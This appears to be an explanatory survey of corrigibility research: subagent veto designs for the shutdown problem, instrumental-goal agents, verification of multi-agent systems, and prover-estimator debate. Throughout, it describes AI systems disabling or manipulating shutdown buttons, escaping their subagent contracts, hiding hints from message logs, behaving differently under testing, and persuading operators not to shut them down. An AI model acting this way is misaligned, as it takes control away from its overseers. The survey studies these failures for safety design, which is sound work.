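A commenter on the later proposal tried to show that its subagents would make a similar deal. In the commenter's example, somebody has entered the AI in a lottery whose prize is many paperclips and control of the button. Three cases are equally likely. In the first, someone else presses the button, and in the second, nobody does. Both subagents get 0 in either case. In the third, the AI wins, which is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The subagents have to agree beforehand whether the AI will press the button if it wins.

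| Plan if the AI wins | Task subagent, given *unpressed* | Shutdown subagent, given *pressed* | Task subagent, under do(unpressed) | Shutdown subagent, under do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If each subagent treats the button's state as an observation, both prefer to keep the button unpressed after a win. This raises the task subagent's average by adding a case with many paperclips, and raises the shutdown subagent's average by removing a bad case. Under the do() operators, each subagent averages over all three cases whatever the plan is, so neither gains from keeping the button unpressed. The commenter accepted this reply from Wentworth.

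### Nash bargaining

Wentworth and Lorell do not specify how the subagents reach agreement. In *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem*, A.H. (2024) tried a standard rule from game theory, which picks the option with the highest product of the two subagents' utilities. Rescaling either utility doesn't change which option the rule picks, and no other option would make one subagent better off without making the other worse off.

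A.H. scales both utilities to lie between 0 and 1. The shutdown utility is c_H if someone presses the button and the system shuts down, c_L if someone presses it and the system carries on, and c_M if nobody presses it. Setting c_L to 0 makes the product 0 whenever the system carries on after a press, so the system will shut down as long as doing so still leaves it some task utility.

But the system still has a reason to influence the button. Suppose the task utility is 0.8 if the system finishes and 0.4 if it stops halfway, the chance of a press is 0.2, and c_H and c_M are both 1. Leaving the button alone gives an expected product of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. Disabling it uses up 0.05 of utility but still gives 0.75, so the system disables it. If c_M is 0.25 instead, an unpressed button yields only 0.2 while a press yields 0.4, so the system will give up some utility to cause a press.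 Both incentives disappear only when the two outcomes have exactly equal value, which here requires a c_M of 0.5. Soares and colleagues had found the same difficulty with assigning a value to shutdown.

A.H. did not claim to have refuted Wentworth and Lorell, and the post leaves out their use of counterfactuals. Wentworth replied that the do() operators were the main missing piece. We can see why using the same numbers. Under do(unpressed), the task subagent gets 0.8 by leaving the button alone and 0.75 by disabling it. Under do(pressed), the shutdown subagent gets 1 either way, provided the system still detects a press. The products are 0.8 and 0.75, so the system leaves the button alone.

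Nash bargaining can also give the subagents unequal bargaining power by raising each utility to its own exponent before multiplying. Wentworth and Lorell would probably give most of the power to the task subagent, so that people can see what the system does when it mostly pursues the task. In the example of the two helpers, the weighted product for a mixed plan is (9 + *p*)^α × (1 − 6*p*)^β, which is highest at *p* = 0 unless α is more than 54 times β. Above that ratio, the system chooses the disobedient agent with some probability. A modest imbalance does no harm here, but the safe ratio depends on the scores, which designers wouldn't know in advance.

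### Bad bets

Each subagent plans as though the button's state had nothing to do with the operators. A commenter warned that other agents could exploit this. Suppose there is an even chance that an operator reaches out and presses the button. An outsider offers a bet that pays the system 12 if the operator's movement and the button's state don't match, and costs it 10 if they do. The task subagent assumes the button is unpressed and the shutdown subagent assumes it is pressed, so each sees a 50% chance of a mismatch. If both value money, each expects to gain 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 = 1, and they accept. But the movement and the button's state always match, so the system loses 10.

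Wentworth did not think this necessarily ruled out the design, since correctable agents will probably be inefficient in some ways. As a first patch, he would add a third subagent that has no preferences about what the system does and only tries to make money in its internal betting market. This subagent would use the ordinary model of the world, in which operators press buttons, so its bets would correct the others' odds. Wentworth didn't know whether it would also bring back an incentive to influence the button. It might, because a trader who has bet on an event may gain by making it happen.

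Another reader objected that the goal in the 2015 paper was an agent with accurate beliefs, and that acting on false ones makes the system less capable. Wentworth answered that the do() operator is part of the planning procedure and need not change what the system believes. Any agent that plans by causal intervention does something similar, though he admitted he hadn't worked out the full explanation for this case. The distinction helps with questions about what the system knows, but the system still loses the 10 because it bets according to its plans.

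### Investments and the default action

The shutdown subagent may also veto useful actions whose benefits come later. Suppose doing nothing gives (0, 0, 0, …) at successive time steps, while a useful action gives (−1, 10, 10, …). The shutdown subagent expects the shutdown button to be pressed before the second step. If it values these numbers the same way the task subagent does, it compares −1 with 0 and vetoes the action, even when the real chance of a press is tiny.

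Wentworth replied that the two subagents have different utility functions, so a loss of 1 on the task needn't be a loss for the shutdown subagent. This answers the example but makes u₂ harder to write, because u₂ has to ignore the ordinary costs of starting a project and still count the harm from machinery that nobody can stop. Wentworth and Lorell assume that someone can supply such a function, as the 2015 paper did, and they stress that theirs has to work.

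Doing nothing is the obvious default because it is unlikely to do much harm. But if the shutdown subagent scores no plan higher than doing nothing, it can veto every plan without lowering its score. Designers could reward it for cooperating, for example by giving it one point whenever the system acts. That reward could also let slightly harmful actions through, since an action that would have scored −0.5 would now score 0.5 and pass.

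### Threats and escapes

A veto also lets each subagent make threats. If the shutdown subagent vetoes the obedient helper, it loses 1 while the task subagent loses 9. It can therefore demand a much larger share and threaten to block everything if refused. The task subagent can try to commit first to refusing such demands. If their commitments conflict, the system falls back on the default, which gets no work done but is safe if the designers chose it well.

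The commenter who raised this problem suggested three fixes and found faults in all of them:

- Designers could measure a subagent's power by how much computation it may use, but this would make the outcome chaotic.
- They could make some vetoes less likely to work, but the subagents could still make threats. A veto that failed one time in ten would also sometimes let the disobedient helper through.
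- They could choose the subagents' initial beliefs about each other so that risky threats look unprofitable. These beliefs would be hard to tune, and might be wrong about similar agents elsewhere.

Wentworth and Lorell had already listed the negotiation procedure as an unsolved problem.

The design also assumes that the subagents only negotiate. The task subagent would get 10 instead of 9 if it could disable the shutdown subagent and build the disobedient helper. One reader expected each subagent to try to destroy the other before the button's state was settled, and doubted that the balance would survive if one became much smarter. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the danger that a subagent will hack its way out and act independently, but they set it aside. This is a serious omission because the design relies on two strong optimisers that each have a reason to search for such an escape.

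### Who protects the button and the operators

A system with no incentive to manipulate its shutdown button may still fail to keep the button accessible. The two subagents have an incentive to read the button's state accurately, because their contract depends on it, but no similar incentive to make sure people can reach it. Suppose building a wall is worth 1 to the task but would block the operators' way to the button. The shutdown subagent plans as though the button will be pressed anyway, so the wall scores 1 for the task subagent and 0 for the shutdown subagent, and neither vetoes it. One commenter imagined the subagents locking the button in a vault full of sensors, with no people inside.

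Wentworth confirmed that the shutdown subagent wouldn't veto the button's removal. The hope is that the task subagent won't bother to remove the button, because it doesn't expect anyone to press it. That protects the button from deliberate sabotage, but the system could still remove it if it got in the way of a project. Wentworth and Lorell concede that the operators are no better protected, because the design gives the system no particular reason to avoid killing them as a side effect of its work.

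The subagents may agree to copy themselves together onto other computers. A reader feared that they would leave behind the equipment that carries the button's signal, because each assumes the signal will be in its favour. Wentworth considers copying harmless as long as the copy respects the signal. He also argues that both subagents would keep the signal accurate, because each expects the button to be in the state it favours, so it can lose only if the signal is wrong. This works if designers apply the do() operator to the button and not to the signal. Designers also have to ensure that the subagents agree with each other and with the operators about what counts as a press, and that they continue to agree as they learn more about the world.

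One reader thought that starting with two goals was a mistake, because people will want an AI that does what they mean, checks with them when it is unsure, and shuts down because they ask it to. Others replied that a separate shutdown mechanism is valuable when the AI has misunderstood its operators' wishes or no longer follows them. The veto design could serve as this mechanism, but only if the operators are still alive and able to reach the button.

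### One subagent for each possible shutdown time

The model has only two time steps, so the operators have one chance to press the button. A reader described a helper that checks the button once, finds it unpressed, and then pursues the task forever. Another participant pointed out that the model isn't meant to handle later presses.

To allow for them, Wentworth and Lorell would use one subagent for each time at which someone could first press the button, and one for the case in which nobody ever does. The subagent for time *T* maximises

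E[u₂ | do(unpressed before *T*, pressed at *T*)].

The last subagent maximises E[u₁ | do(unpressed at all times)]. If the operators could press the button in any minute of a day, the system would have 1,441 subagents. Subagents that expect a later press would then veto the helper that checks only once.

More subagents also mean more vetoes. If each of the 1,441 subagents independently had a 0.1% chance of vetoing a plan, the system would reject the plan about 76% of the time. Subagents for neighbouring minutes would plan almost identically, so their vetoes wouldn't be independent and the real figure could be much lower. One participant thought the method might therefore work even with a continuous range of times, but suspected the method would then lose its guarantee against manipulation.

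Similarity helps less if people want to give the system other instructions. Wentworth and Lorell suggest a separate subagent for every sequence of instructions that could come through the interface. Ten possible instructions at each of six steps would give a million sequences. A request for a fusion power plant has little in common with one for a chocolate cake, so the subagents for these two requests might object to quite different plans.

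*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) avoids the negotiation by using a single POST-agent in place of all these subagents. Wentworth says that Thornley's work made him think of using subagents, but that he never understood it well enough to say how the two proposals relate. Thornley doubts that trades like the one with the 100 futures would undermine his approach, because his agents would already prefer not to resist shutdown, and such trades can create new preferences but not reverse existing ones.

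Wentworth and Lorell also speculate that some form of corrigibility may be normal in any agent made of parts, because the parts would otherwise fight one another. Their veto design offers little evidence for this, since its subagents have conflicting final goals and cooperate only because of the contracts and vetoes the designers provide.

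## Subagents whose goals are all instrumental

An agent wants a *terminal goal* for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* only because it helps with some other goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell argue that instrumental goals come with many of the limits people want in a corrigible agent, and they suggest building an AI that has only instrumental goals.

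### From one errand to a shared kitchen

A cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is ready. But suppose the cook first has to go out for cocoa. If the oven melts during that errand, there will be no cake, so the cook has a reason to fetch the cocoa without ruining the oven or smashing the eggs. Nobody has to write these limits down, because they follow from the purpose of the errand.

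The cook also has a reason to drop the errand once it stops being useful, for example after finding cocoa at the back of the cupboard. But the cook drops it for the sake of the cake, and nothing in the example makes the cook willing to give up the cake when somebody else asks.

In the next example, the cook works in a large restaurant and cares only about its long-term success, so baking the cake is now an instrumental goal too. The cook doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it avoids wasting ingredients or damaging tools that other dishes might need. It also shares the kitchen with other cooks. If one cook leaves the eggs in an unexpected place, the others lose time looking for them, so each cook has a reason to be predictable and to let the others see what is going on.

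Wentworth and Lorell's argument up to this point is good as long as the cooks share an end and know what the others need. Even then, a cook has reason to protect the others' instrumental goals only as far as the shared end requires. A commenter pointed out, for example, that a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which makes every other cook's immediate goal impossible for weeks.

### From the kitchen to the whole world

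Many plans in a restaurant need clean plates, counter space and money. Agents with very different final goals have a reason to acquire such resources, which is the usual argument for expecting a capable AI to seek power. A cook whose only goal is one cake might seize all the plates in case they are useful, while a cook who bakes for the restaurant's sake would leave them for the others and might wash some.

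Wentworth and Lorell extend this to agents with other goals. They concede that a cook devoted to the restaurant might harm a taxi driver in another city. But if most plans in the restaurant need only plates, space and money, a cook who leaves these available will seldom get in the way of others, whatever their goals. An AI could likewise leave available the resources that most plans worldwide need. This step is a conjecture, because plans in the wider world may not rely on such a short list of shared resources.

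Wentworth and Lorell then conjecture that the terminal goal is unnecessary. A general-purpose mind has to handle subgoals anyway, so its highest goals could also be instrumental. They expect such an AI to stay out of people's way, behave predictably and make information about its behaviour easy to obtain. Because these properties all come from one idea, they also hope that it will produce other desirable properties nobody has thought to ask for.

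It is unclear what would keep such a mind's goals instrumental. A commenter pictured each goal as a point with an arrow to the goal it serves. If there are finitely many goals and none is terminal, following the arrows must eventually lead back to an earlier goal. For example, an AI might make batteries to run its robots and run the robots to make batteries, and neither goal would give it a reason to consider people. In the discussion of *managed vs unmanaged agency* (2026), a participant suggested that goals could manage one another without one agent above them all. That would remove the strict hierarchy, but the limits on each goal would still depend on the other goals.

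### Corrigibility as tool-ness

In the earlier *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell traced similar limits to the way people plan. Someone decorating a flat may choose the paintings and decide later how to fix them to the wall. This works only if filling the gap doesn't upset the rest of the plan. A tool fills similar gaps in many plans, so a good one has few side effects almost anywhere. A screwdriver that shoots flames from its handle may turn screws well, but it is a bad tool in a wooden building. Wentworth and Lorell regard a system as corrigible to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool.

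Nearly every task is also easier if people can see what is happening and adjust. A drill that gives no feedback when the resistance suddenly rises will strip screws and crack wood. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat visibility and correctability as requirements of almost any task, though not as part of the definition of a tool.

This differs from weak search. Kulveit's 2022 list included satisficing and a penalty on reasoning, but Wentworth and Lorell don't think corrigibility requires either. A tool may solve its subproblem extremely well, as long as doing so causes no side effects and people can still see and correct the work.

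Suppose there are 100 equally common recipes for the restaurant's cake, and the 20 that taste best occupy every oven all evening. A 10% quantiliser picks at random from the best ten, so it always blocks the ovens. An agent that rules out those 20 and takes the best of the other 80 never blocks them, however hard it searches. But this agent has to recognise the side effect in every recipe that has it. If it misses one of the 20, it will certainly choose that one, because it tastes better than the remaining 80. A 10% quantiliser choosing from the same 81 recipes would pick it about 12% of the time. Designers might therefore want to combine quantilising with ruling out known side effects.

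A commenter objected that real tools have side effects, such as the noise of an industrial drill, and proposed allowing any that the operators know about and approve. Wentworth and Lorell leave open what counts as a side effect, which depends on how people divide problems into parts. They want to find patterns in these divisions that different people recognise.

The user of a tool has to decide what to do and which parts to hand over. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that nobody could simply ask a corrigible AI to "solve alignment", because people are still confused about what that involves. A screwdriver's limits come from the plans of the person holding it. The 2025 proposal removes the user, so its AI would have to get by with limits common to most plans.

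### Agents with other ends

One critic in the discussion argued that the cooks cooperate because they want the same thing, and that any two agents that know they share an end will coordinate, whether or not their goals are instrumental. The critic accepted that an agent will want its own limbs to be correctable. The important question is whether people can build an AI that stays as correctable as a limb when it is far more powerful than its supervisors. The critic predicted that an AI with only instrumental goals would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and learn to guard its resources from people.

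Wentworth replied that this confuses subagents with subgoals. He pictures each instrumental goal as an optimisation problem with constraints that protect other subgoals, and hopes that roughly the same constraints appear whatever the final goal is. The AI could then convert the universe into batteries only if this left most other plans intact. It might still build on a large scale, but others could easily use its batteries and robots. Elsewhere in the discussion, he described the central idea as acting *as though* other subagents in the environment were working towards one's own terminal goal.

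This is a reasonable answer to the charge of hoarding, but it protects only what most plans need, such as batteries. Breathable air matters mainly to plans that involve living things, so whether the constraints protect it depends on which possible final goals the designers count. As one reader noted, a cook's consideration for other cooks does little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The same reader thought the idea might still let designers aim at a broad region of goals instead of a single point, which is a more modest and more believable claim than Wentworth and Lorell's.

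Acting as though everyone shares one's goal is also risky around enemies. A cook who treats a burglar as a colleague, for example, will tell him where the money is. One participant argued that the whole approach fails in law enforcement and war, where it helps to be unpredictable, distrustful and quick to gather resources. Another answered that alignment research involves far less conflict. But the problem can arise wherever an AI has operators. To an agent in the middle of a plan, someone reaching for the off-switch looks much like an adversary, but a corrigible agent has to let that person switch it off.

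Another commenter thought the reasoning fails once an agent is so powerful that nobody else can constrain it. That objection would be decisive if the cooks behaved well for fear of retaliation, but the cocoa errand has limits even when the cook is alone in the kitchen. The objection therefore applies to the conjectured extension to strangers, not to the original argument.

### Paralysis, bypasses and prices

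After Wentworth's explanation, the critic found the idea interesting but doubted that constraints would work in practice. An agent with a final goal can check each action against it to keep a subgoal from harming the larger plan. Without a final goal, the agent has to restrict itself to local and reversible changes, and the critic thinks such restrictions are usually either crippling or brittle. A strict rule would prevent all cooking, because any egg one cook uses is unavailable to the others. Under a looser rule, the agent has an incentive to look for harmful actions that the rule permits. For instance, an agent constrained by an impact measure might escape the constraint by building a second agent, as Armstrong's robot did.

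Another participant suggested prices. An AI that can't plan every robot's movements jointly could charge each of its subgoals for the resources it uses. Suppose two cooks share an oven for three hours, and each extra hour adds the following value to their dishes:

| Oven time | Cake | Roast |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | 9 | 7 |
| Second hour | 4 | 6 |
| Third hour | 1 | 2 |

If the cake's cook ignores the roast and takes all three hours, the total value is 14. If each hour of oven time costs 5, the cake's cook takes one hour and the roast's cook takes two, for a total of 22, the highest possible. Neither cook needs to know anything about the other's dish, and neither is banned from using the oven.

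The critic mostly agreed, but said that some harms are very hard to price, such as damage to the AI's reputation among people who react in complicated ways. The critic also became less inclined to expect hard constraints in practice. Wentworth answered that he didn't particularly expect them either, and had mentioned them mainly to illustrate the concept. In terms of prices, a corrigible system would respect whatever "property rights" are useful for many different top-level goals. Others in the thread noted that stable prices may not exist when one agent's demand depends on what others have, as with social networks. Prices also reflect only what the system values. The price of the oven takes account of the roast because the restaurant wants to sell it, but no price takes account of the taxi driver's interests.

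### Nobody to obey

The critic's own solution to paralysis is to have the agent stop and consult its *principal*, the person it serves, whenever a plan seems unusually hard to reverse. Wentworth and Lorell's AI doesn't necessarily have a principal, and the restaurant in their example has no owner.

Suppose an AI's operators tell it to shut down while it is building the heat-pump factory, and a hundred suppliers are counting on that factory. An agent that tries not to obstruct anyone's plans has no obvious reason to put the operators first. It might keep building out of consideration for the suppliers, which would not be corrigible. Hudson also treats corrigibility as a property of goals, but defines a corrigible goal as one that allows changes requested through designated channels, so the designers decide who can make them. Harms's single-goal proposal, which he described to Wiblin, likewise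 aims for an AI that is broadly obedient to people. The critic thought Wentworth and Lorell's idea might be most useful as a source of rules of thumb or training examples for an agent that does have a principal.

An AI might also talk its operators out of stopping it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes groups the proposal with methods that minimise impact, and argues that such methods can't distinguish good advice from manipulation. Advice, manipulation and plain facts can all change what people want. If the AI tells the operators that the factory is polluting a river, they may abandon the project. A rule against changing people's goals would discourage this warning, but without any such rule the AI could persuade them not to press the button. The cooks avoid this problem because they all have the same fixed final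 goal.

### Formalising and testing the idea

Wentworth and Lorell want researchers to define an instrumental goal exactly, including its implicit constraints. They propose to

1. choose a class of optimisation problems and a way of dividing them into subproblems;
2. check on examples that the expected limits appear;
3. write down these limits explicitly;
4. repeat this for other kinds of problem and look for common patterns;
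5. look for a proof or other argument that one formulation is uniquely right.

One commenter began to sketch what such a definition would need. Dividing a problem works only if most parts of the world affect few others, and actions can change which parts affect each other. Moving a hot pan next to the butter, for example, links two things that were separate. The agent would therefore have to keep track of these links and preserve the ones that other plans rely on. Another commenter had tried splitting some personal goals into smaller and smaller ones and found that they didn't divide naturally, but later considered this weak evidence.

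Wentworth and Lorell suggest experiments that train a system to solve large problems together with many copies of itself or with other systems. It is uncertain whether this would produce instrumental goals that stay limited, since people often become absorbed in a subgoal and pursue it in ways that defeat its purpose. An experimenter could check for this by asking an agent to bake a chocolate cake, cancelling the request, and seeing whether the agent still goes out for cocoa.

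The experiment would also need outsiders, because testing only cooperating copies would not reveal whether they disregard everyone else. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to collaborate in training, but they still attacked another company. Although their training did not test Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, their behaviour resembles that of the cook who looks after the restaurant and has no concern for the taxi driver.

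## Verifying a system built from subagents

OpenAI learned only after the attack on Hugging Face that its training had rewarded improvised communication between agents. A verifier has to establish such facts before a system runs, which for a system built from subagents means four claims.

| Claim | What could support it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| *Limits*: each part stays within its limit | Tests of the part, a proof about its code, a cap that outside software enforces | Situations that the tests left out, or a part that behaves differently when it recognises a test |
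| *Channels*: parts influence one another only through known channels | Separate machines, a log of all messages, testers who try to pass hidden ones | Hints inside permitted messages, or shared files that nobody monitors |
| *Abort*: an abort reaches every created agent | A complete list of running agents, regular drills, authorisation that expires | Agents missing from the list, jobs waiting in a queue, machines outside the operators' control |
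| *Whole*: these facts together bound what the system does | A proof that combines the other claims and states the bound | Harms that need several parts, copies that fail together, a false assumption about the world |

Tests can show that each subagent is reliable without showing that the whole system is. Suppose a subagent stays within its limit in 1,000 test runs. If the runs are independent and resemble real use, the testers can be 95% confident that it breaks its limit in less than about 0.3% of runs. But if a system ran 1,000 subagents once each, and each had a 0.3% failure rate, at least one would break its limit about 95% of the time. To be equally confident that this happens less than 1% of the time, the testers would need about 300,000 test runs of each subagent with no failures.

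Even a complete message log may not establish the claim about channels. In one variation of the MONA loan task, the agent hid hints in text it was supposed to write, and a log would have recorded the text without revealing the hints. The claim about the whole system also needs its own argument. In the pressure-tank example, all three agents stayed within their limits, but a burst became a thousand times more likely.

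### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Software engineers have a standard way to derive a property of a whole program from facts about its components. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component has a contract: it guarantees some property as long as its surroundings meet an assumption. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ for "component M guarantees P in any surroundings that meet A". The basic rule for two components is

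if ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩.

Here "true" means that the component needs no assumption, and ∥ means that the two components run together.

Suppose M₁ controls a robot arm in the heat-pump factory and M₂ is the coordinator. The coordinator's engineers prove that it always sends the arm a stop signal within two seconds of an abort order. The arm's engineers prove that the arm stops within three seconds of a signal. It follows that the arm stops within five seconds of the order. Neither team has to read the other's program, and the company can replace the arm without rechecking the coordinator, provided the new arm meets the same contract.

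At least one component's guarantee has to hold unconditionally. Suppose a proposer guarantees honest plans as long as the critic reports faults, and the critic guarantees to report faults as long as the proposer writes honest plans. If the two collude, neither has broken its contract, because neither assumption holds. Engineers can use circular contracts safely when each guarantee depends only on earlier behaviour. For example, each component may guarantee to behave properly at one step if the other did so at the step before, with both behaving properly at the start.

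A trained network has no such contract. Its developers know which examples it learned from, but not the full range of inputs for which it will behave well. They could assume that its inputs will resemble the training data, but until somebody defines "resemble", nobody can prove that another component's outputs meet this assumption. The guarantee is also hard to write, because engineers can measure whether an arm has stopped but have no formal test for whether a plan is honest. If the parts communicate in ordinary language, the assumption must also cover every message that another capable component might produce.

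Designers can recover some contracts by placing a small conventional program between the network and the world. If this program rejects any pressure setting outside a fixed range, the setting will stay within that range regardless of what the network has learned. A program that receives all three tank settings could also reject the dangerous combination. But someone has to think of that combination beforehand, and no simple program can check whether a 200-page plan contains a hidden flaw.

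### What Safeguarded AI would have to prove

In his plan for an open agency architecture, davidad wants people to write the missing specification. The 2022 draft, which his Safeguarded AI programme has largely replaced, describes the kind of statement a verifier would have to prove.

Alongside the formal model of the world, it requires a set of features that people can understand, such as the amount of a pollutant in a river. A value near 0 is good. The draft's hypothesis is that if all the features stay near 0, humanity is very probably safe from an existential catastrophe. For a policy π, the statement is roughly

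for every model M in the set: P(all features stay near 0 until time *T*, given M and π) ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose three models of the river near the factory give the policy a 0.1%, 0.3% and 2% chance of polluting it. If the limit is 1% under every model, the policy fails because of the third, even though the average is 0.8%. The real world should be close to at least one model in the set. The set must also be narrow enough that some useful policy passes under every model.

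People would have to understand the world model as well as they understand existing science. In davidad's plan, some AI services would help them find its weak points by searching for events the model allows but people would find very surprising. Others would search for outcomes that meet the formal requirements but that people would strongly disapprove of. He thinks reviewers can cope with a very large specification, noting that at least three people have reviewed every line of Google's several billion lines of code. He also warns that reading an AI's explanation is no substitute for understanding the specification. The Google comparison suggests that people can review something that large, but reviewed software still has bugs, and here the search for a policy would also be a search for anything the reviewers missed.

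According to davidad, such a check could rule out misaligned behaviour, whatever its cause, relative to the specification. But the proof can be valid and the river still polluted if a drain missing from the model connects the factory to the river. To establish the claim about aborts, the model would also have to include the computers, networks and people that a created agent might use, such as a rented server.

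The reader who summarised part of the plan thought that if the method works, there should be a much smaller example in which only mild policies pass the check. They reported that davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

### Checking arbitrary agents

A verifier may also have to check an agent that was not designed to be verified, such as one an attacker has modified. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

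The proof relies on the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Given any program P, we can build an agent that runs P, does nothing else while P is running, and disables its off-switch if P halts. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when P halts, so a program that could correctly verify corrigibility for every agent would also solve the halting problem.

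More powerful oversight does not remove the limit. Nayebi extends the result to agents and verifiers that can consult the records of an oversight method such as amplification. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a verifier with access to an oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether an ordinary program halts. The paper explains that the oracle raises the limit by exactly one level, because programs that use the oracle have their own halting problem.

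These theorems concern verifiers that must be right about *every* agent, so they don't prevent anyone from proving that a particular agent is safe. For example, we can prove that a program that only counts to ten will stop. A verifier can also reject any agent whose safety it can't prove. It will then reject some safe agents, but it won't have to approve a dangerous one.

Designers can therefore make systems checkable by building them from components with a fixed memory, a short list of permitted actions and no open-ended loops. A fixed memory alone is not enough, because even one kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, too many to check one by one. The program must also be simple enough for a proof to cover huge groups of states at once.

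Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to restrict themselves to checkable agents. More realistically, designers could keep the off-switch, the message channels and the software that launches agents simple enough for proofs, and leave the networks unrestricted. This partial restriction would support the claims about channels and aborts much more than the claim about each part's limits.

### Certificates for a fixed number of steps

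Nayebi instead proposes checking an agent for only a fixed number of steps, H. He argues that a verifier can do this efficiently for any agent, over runs about as long as current adversarial tests, which span thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The verifier simulates the agent many times in its environment, estimates how often the agent violates corrigibility within H steps, and reports "safe" if the estimate is below one quarter.

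This procedure establishes less than is stated in the theorem. Under the theorem, an agent is safe only if it has *zero* probability of a violation within H steps, but an agent that resists shutdown in one run out of ten would produce an estimate of about 0.1 and would usually pass. The procedure does work for agents that either always or never violate corrigibility in a given environment.

When an agent acts randomly, it can be extremely hard to tell whether the probability of a given action is zero or just tiny. Suppose an agent guesses the solution to a logic puzzle at random and disables its off-switch only if the guess is correct. To certify that the probability of disabling it is zero, the verifier would have to know that the puzzle has no solution, and no known method can settle this efficiently for all such puzzles.

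Nayebi also wants the check to reveal only whether the agent is safe, so that developers can keep their models and users' data private. But someone has to run the simulations, so the verifier must either have a copy of the agent or trust the people who run it.

An agent can also start misbehaving only after a check ends. If it obeys for 10,000 steps and then ignores its operators, a check of 9,999 steps finds nothing wrong. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves more generally that, for any dangerous program a step-limited check can catch, another program computes the same thing too slowly for the check to catch it.

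Operators could make a short certificate more useful by ending every run after H steps and restarting the agent from the state the verifier checked. The certificate would then cover each run, provided that nothing important carries over between runs and the environment still matches the one the verifier checked. This fails if the agent leaves notes for its next run or launches another agent. A certificate for one part's limits therefore also depends on the claims about channels and created agents.

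### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

When proofs and tests are impractical, people may have to judge an AI's argument that a system is safe. One proposal is *debate*, in which one AI defends an answer and another attacks it. In a recursive debate, the defender divides its argument into smaller claims and the opponent chooses one to dispute. They repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge.

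In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a weakness of this method, the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument is wrong but nobody can find the faulty step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with prime numbers. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes, but the defender claims that it is prime. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. The defender divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both AIs know that the argument is false, but neither can find the faulty range without factoring the number, which is so hard that common encryption relies on it.

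If one range in ten is faulty and the opponent picks at random, it has a 10% chance of choosing the faulty one. Each time the defender divides a range into ten, the opponent has to guess again. After six rounds, the chance that it has picked the faulty range every time is one in a million.

The same thing could happen with an argument that divides "this factory is safe" into claims about individual agents. Amplification is vulnerable in the same way.

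### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. It no longer has to find the fault, only to estimate how likely each piece is to be true. They call the defender Alice and the opponent Bob:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into pieces.
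3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false pieces. If these new estimates imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she earns a reward. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses.
4. Alice chooses one piece, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with Bob's probability for that piece. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

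In the example of the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one range is faulty and that each is equally likely to be at fault. Each piece then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero, so Bob can reject the argument without knowing where the fault is. If Alice doesn't know either, the piece she picks will probably be true, and she has little to gain by disputing Bob's estimate because it will be wrong by only 0.1.

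Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward and takes not much more computation than hers. This requires dividing arguments into only a few pieces at a time, because their bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* pieces, which is 512 for three pieces and about a billion for ten.

### The need for stable arguments

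Bob could use the same estimates against a correct argument. Suppose all ten pieces are true, but he says that exactly one is false. Each estimate is wrong by only 0.1, but his conclusion about the whole argument is completely wrong. An honest Alice would gain little by disputing any single piece.

To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each piece has a probability of at most ε of differing from its true value, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If an argument needs all ten of its pieces to be true, its ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each piece can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

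Arguments from many pieces of evidence are more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the positive ones, would have to change from positive to negative. If the ones that change are chosen at random, each positive study has a 25% chance of being wrong. Errors of 0.25 per study can therefore reverse the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

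With a small ρ, training needs far fewer debates to produce a useful signal. If Bob picked pieces at random in an ordinary recursive debate with ten pieces and five rounds, he would catch a single fault once in 100,000 debates. With the new method and a ρ of 4, he would catch it about once in 4⁵ debates, or roughly a thousand.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, so instability makes it less useful but doesn't help false arguments win. The argument that all 1,000 agents stay within their limits has a ρ of 1,000, because every piece must hold. If three working barriers can each stop a runaway agent alone, the argument that at least one of them will do so has a ρ of only 1, because it fails only if all three fail. Redundant safeguards therefore make a system both safer and easier to verify by debate.

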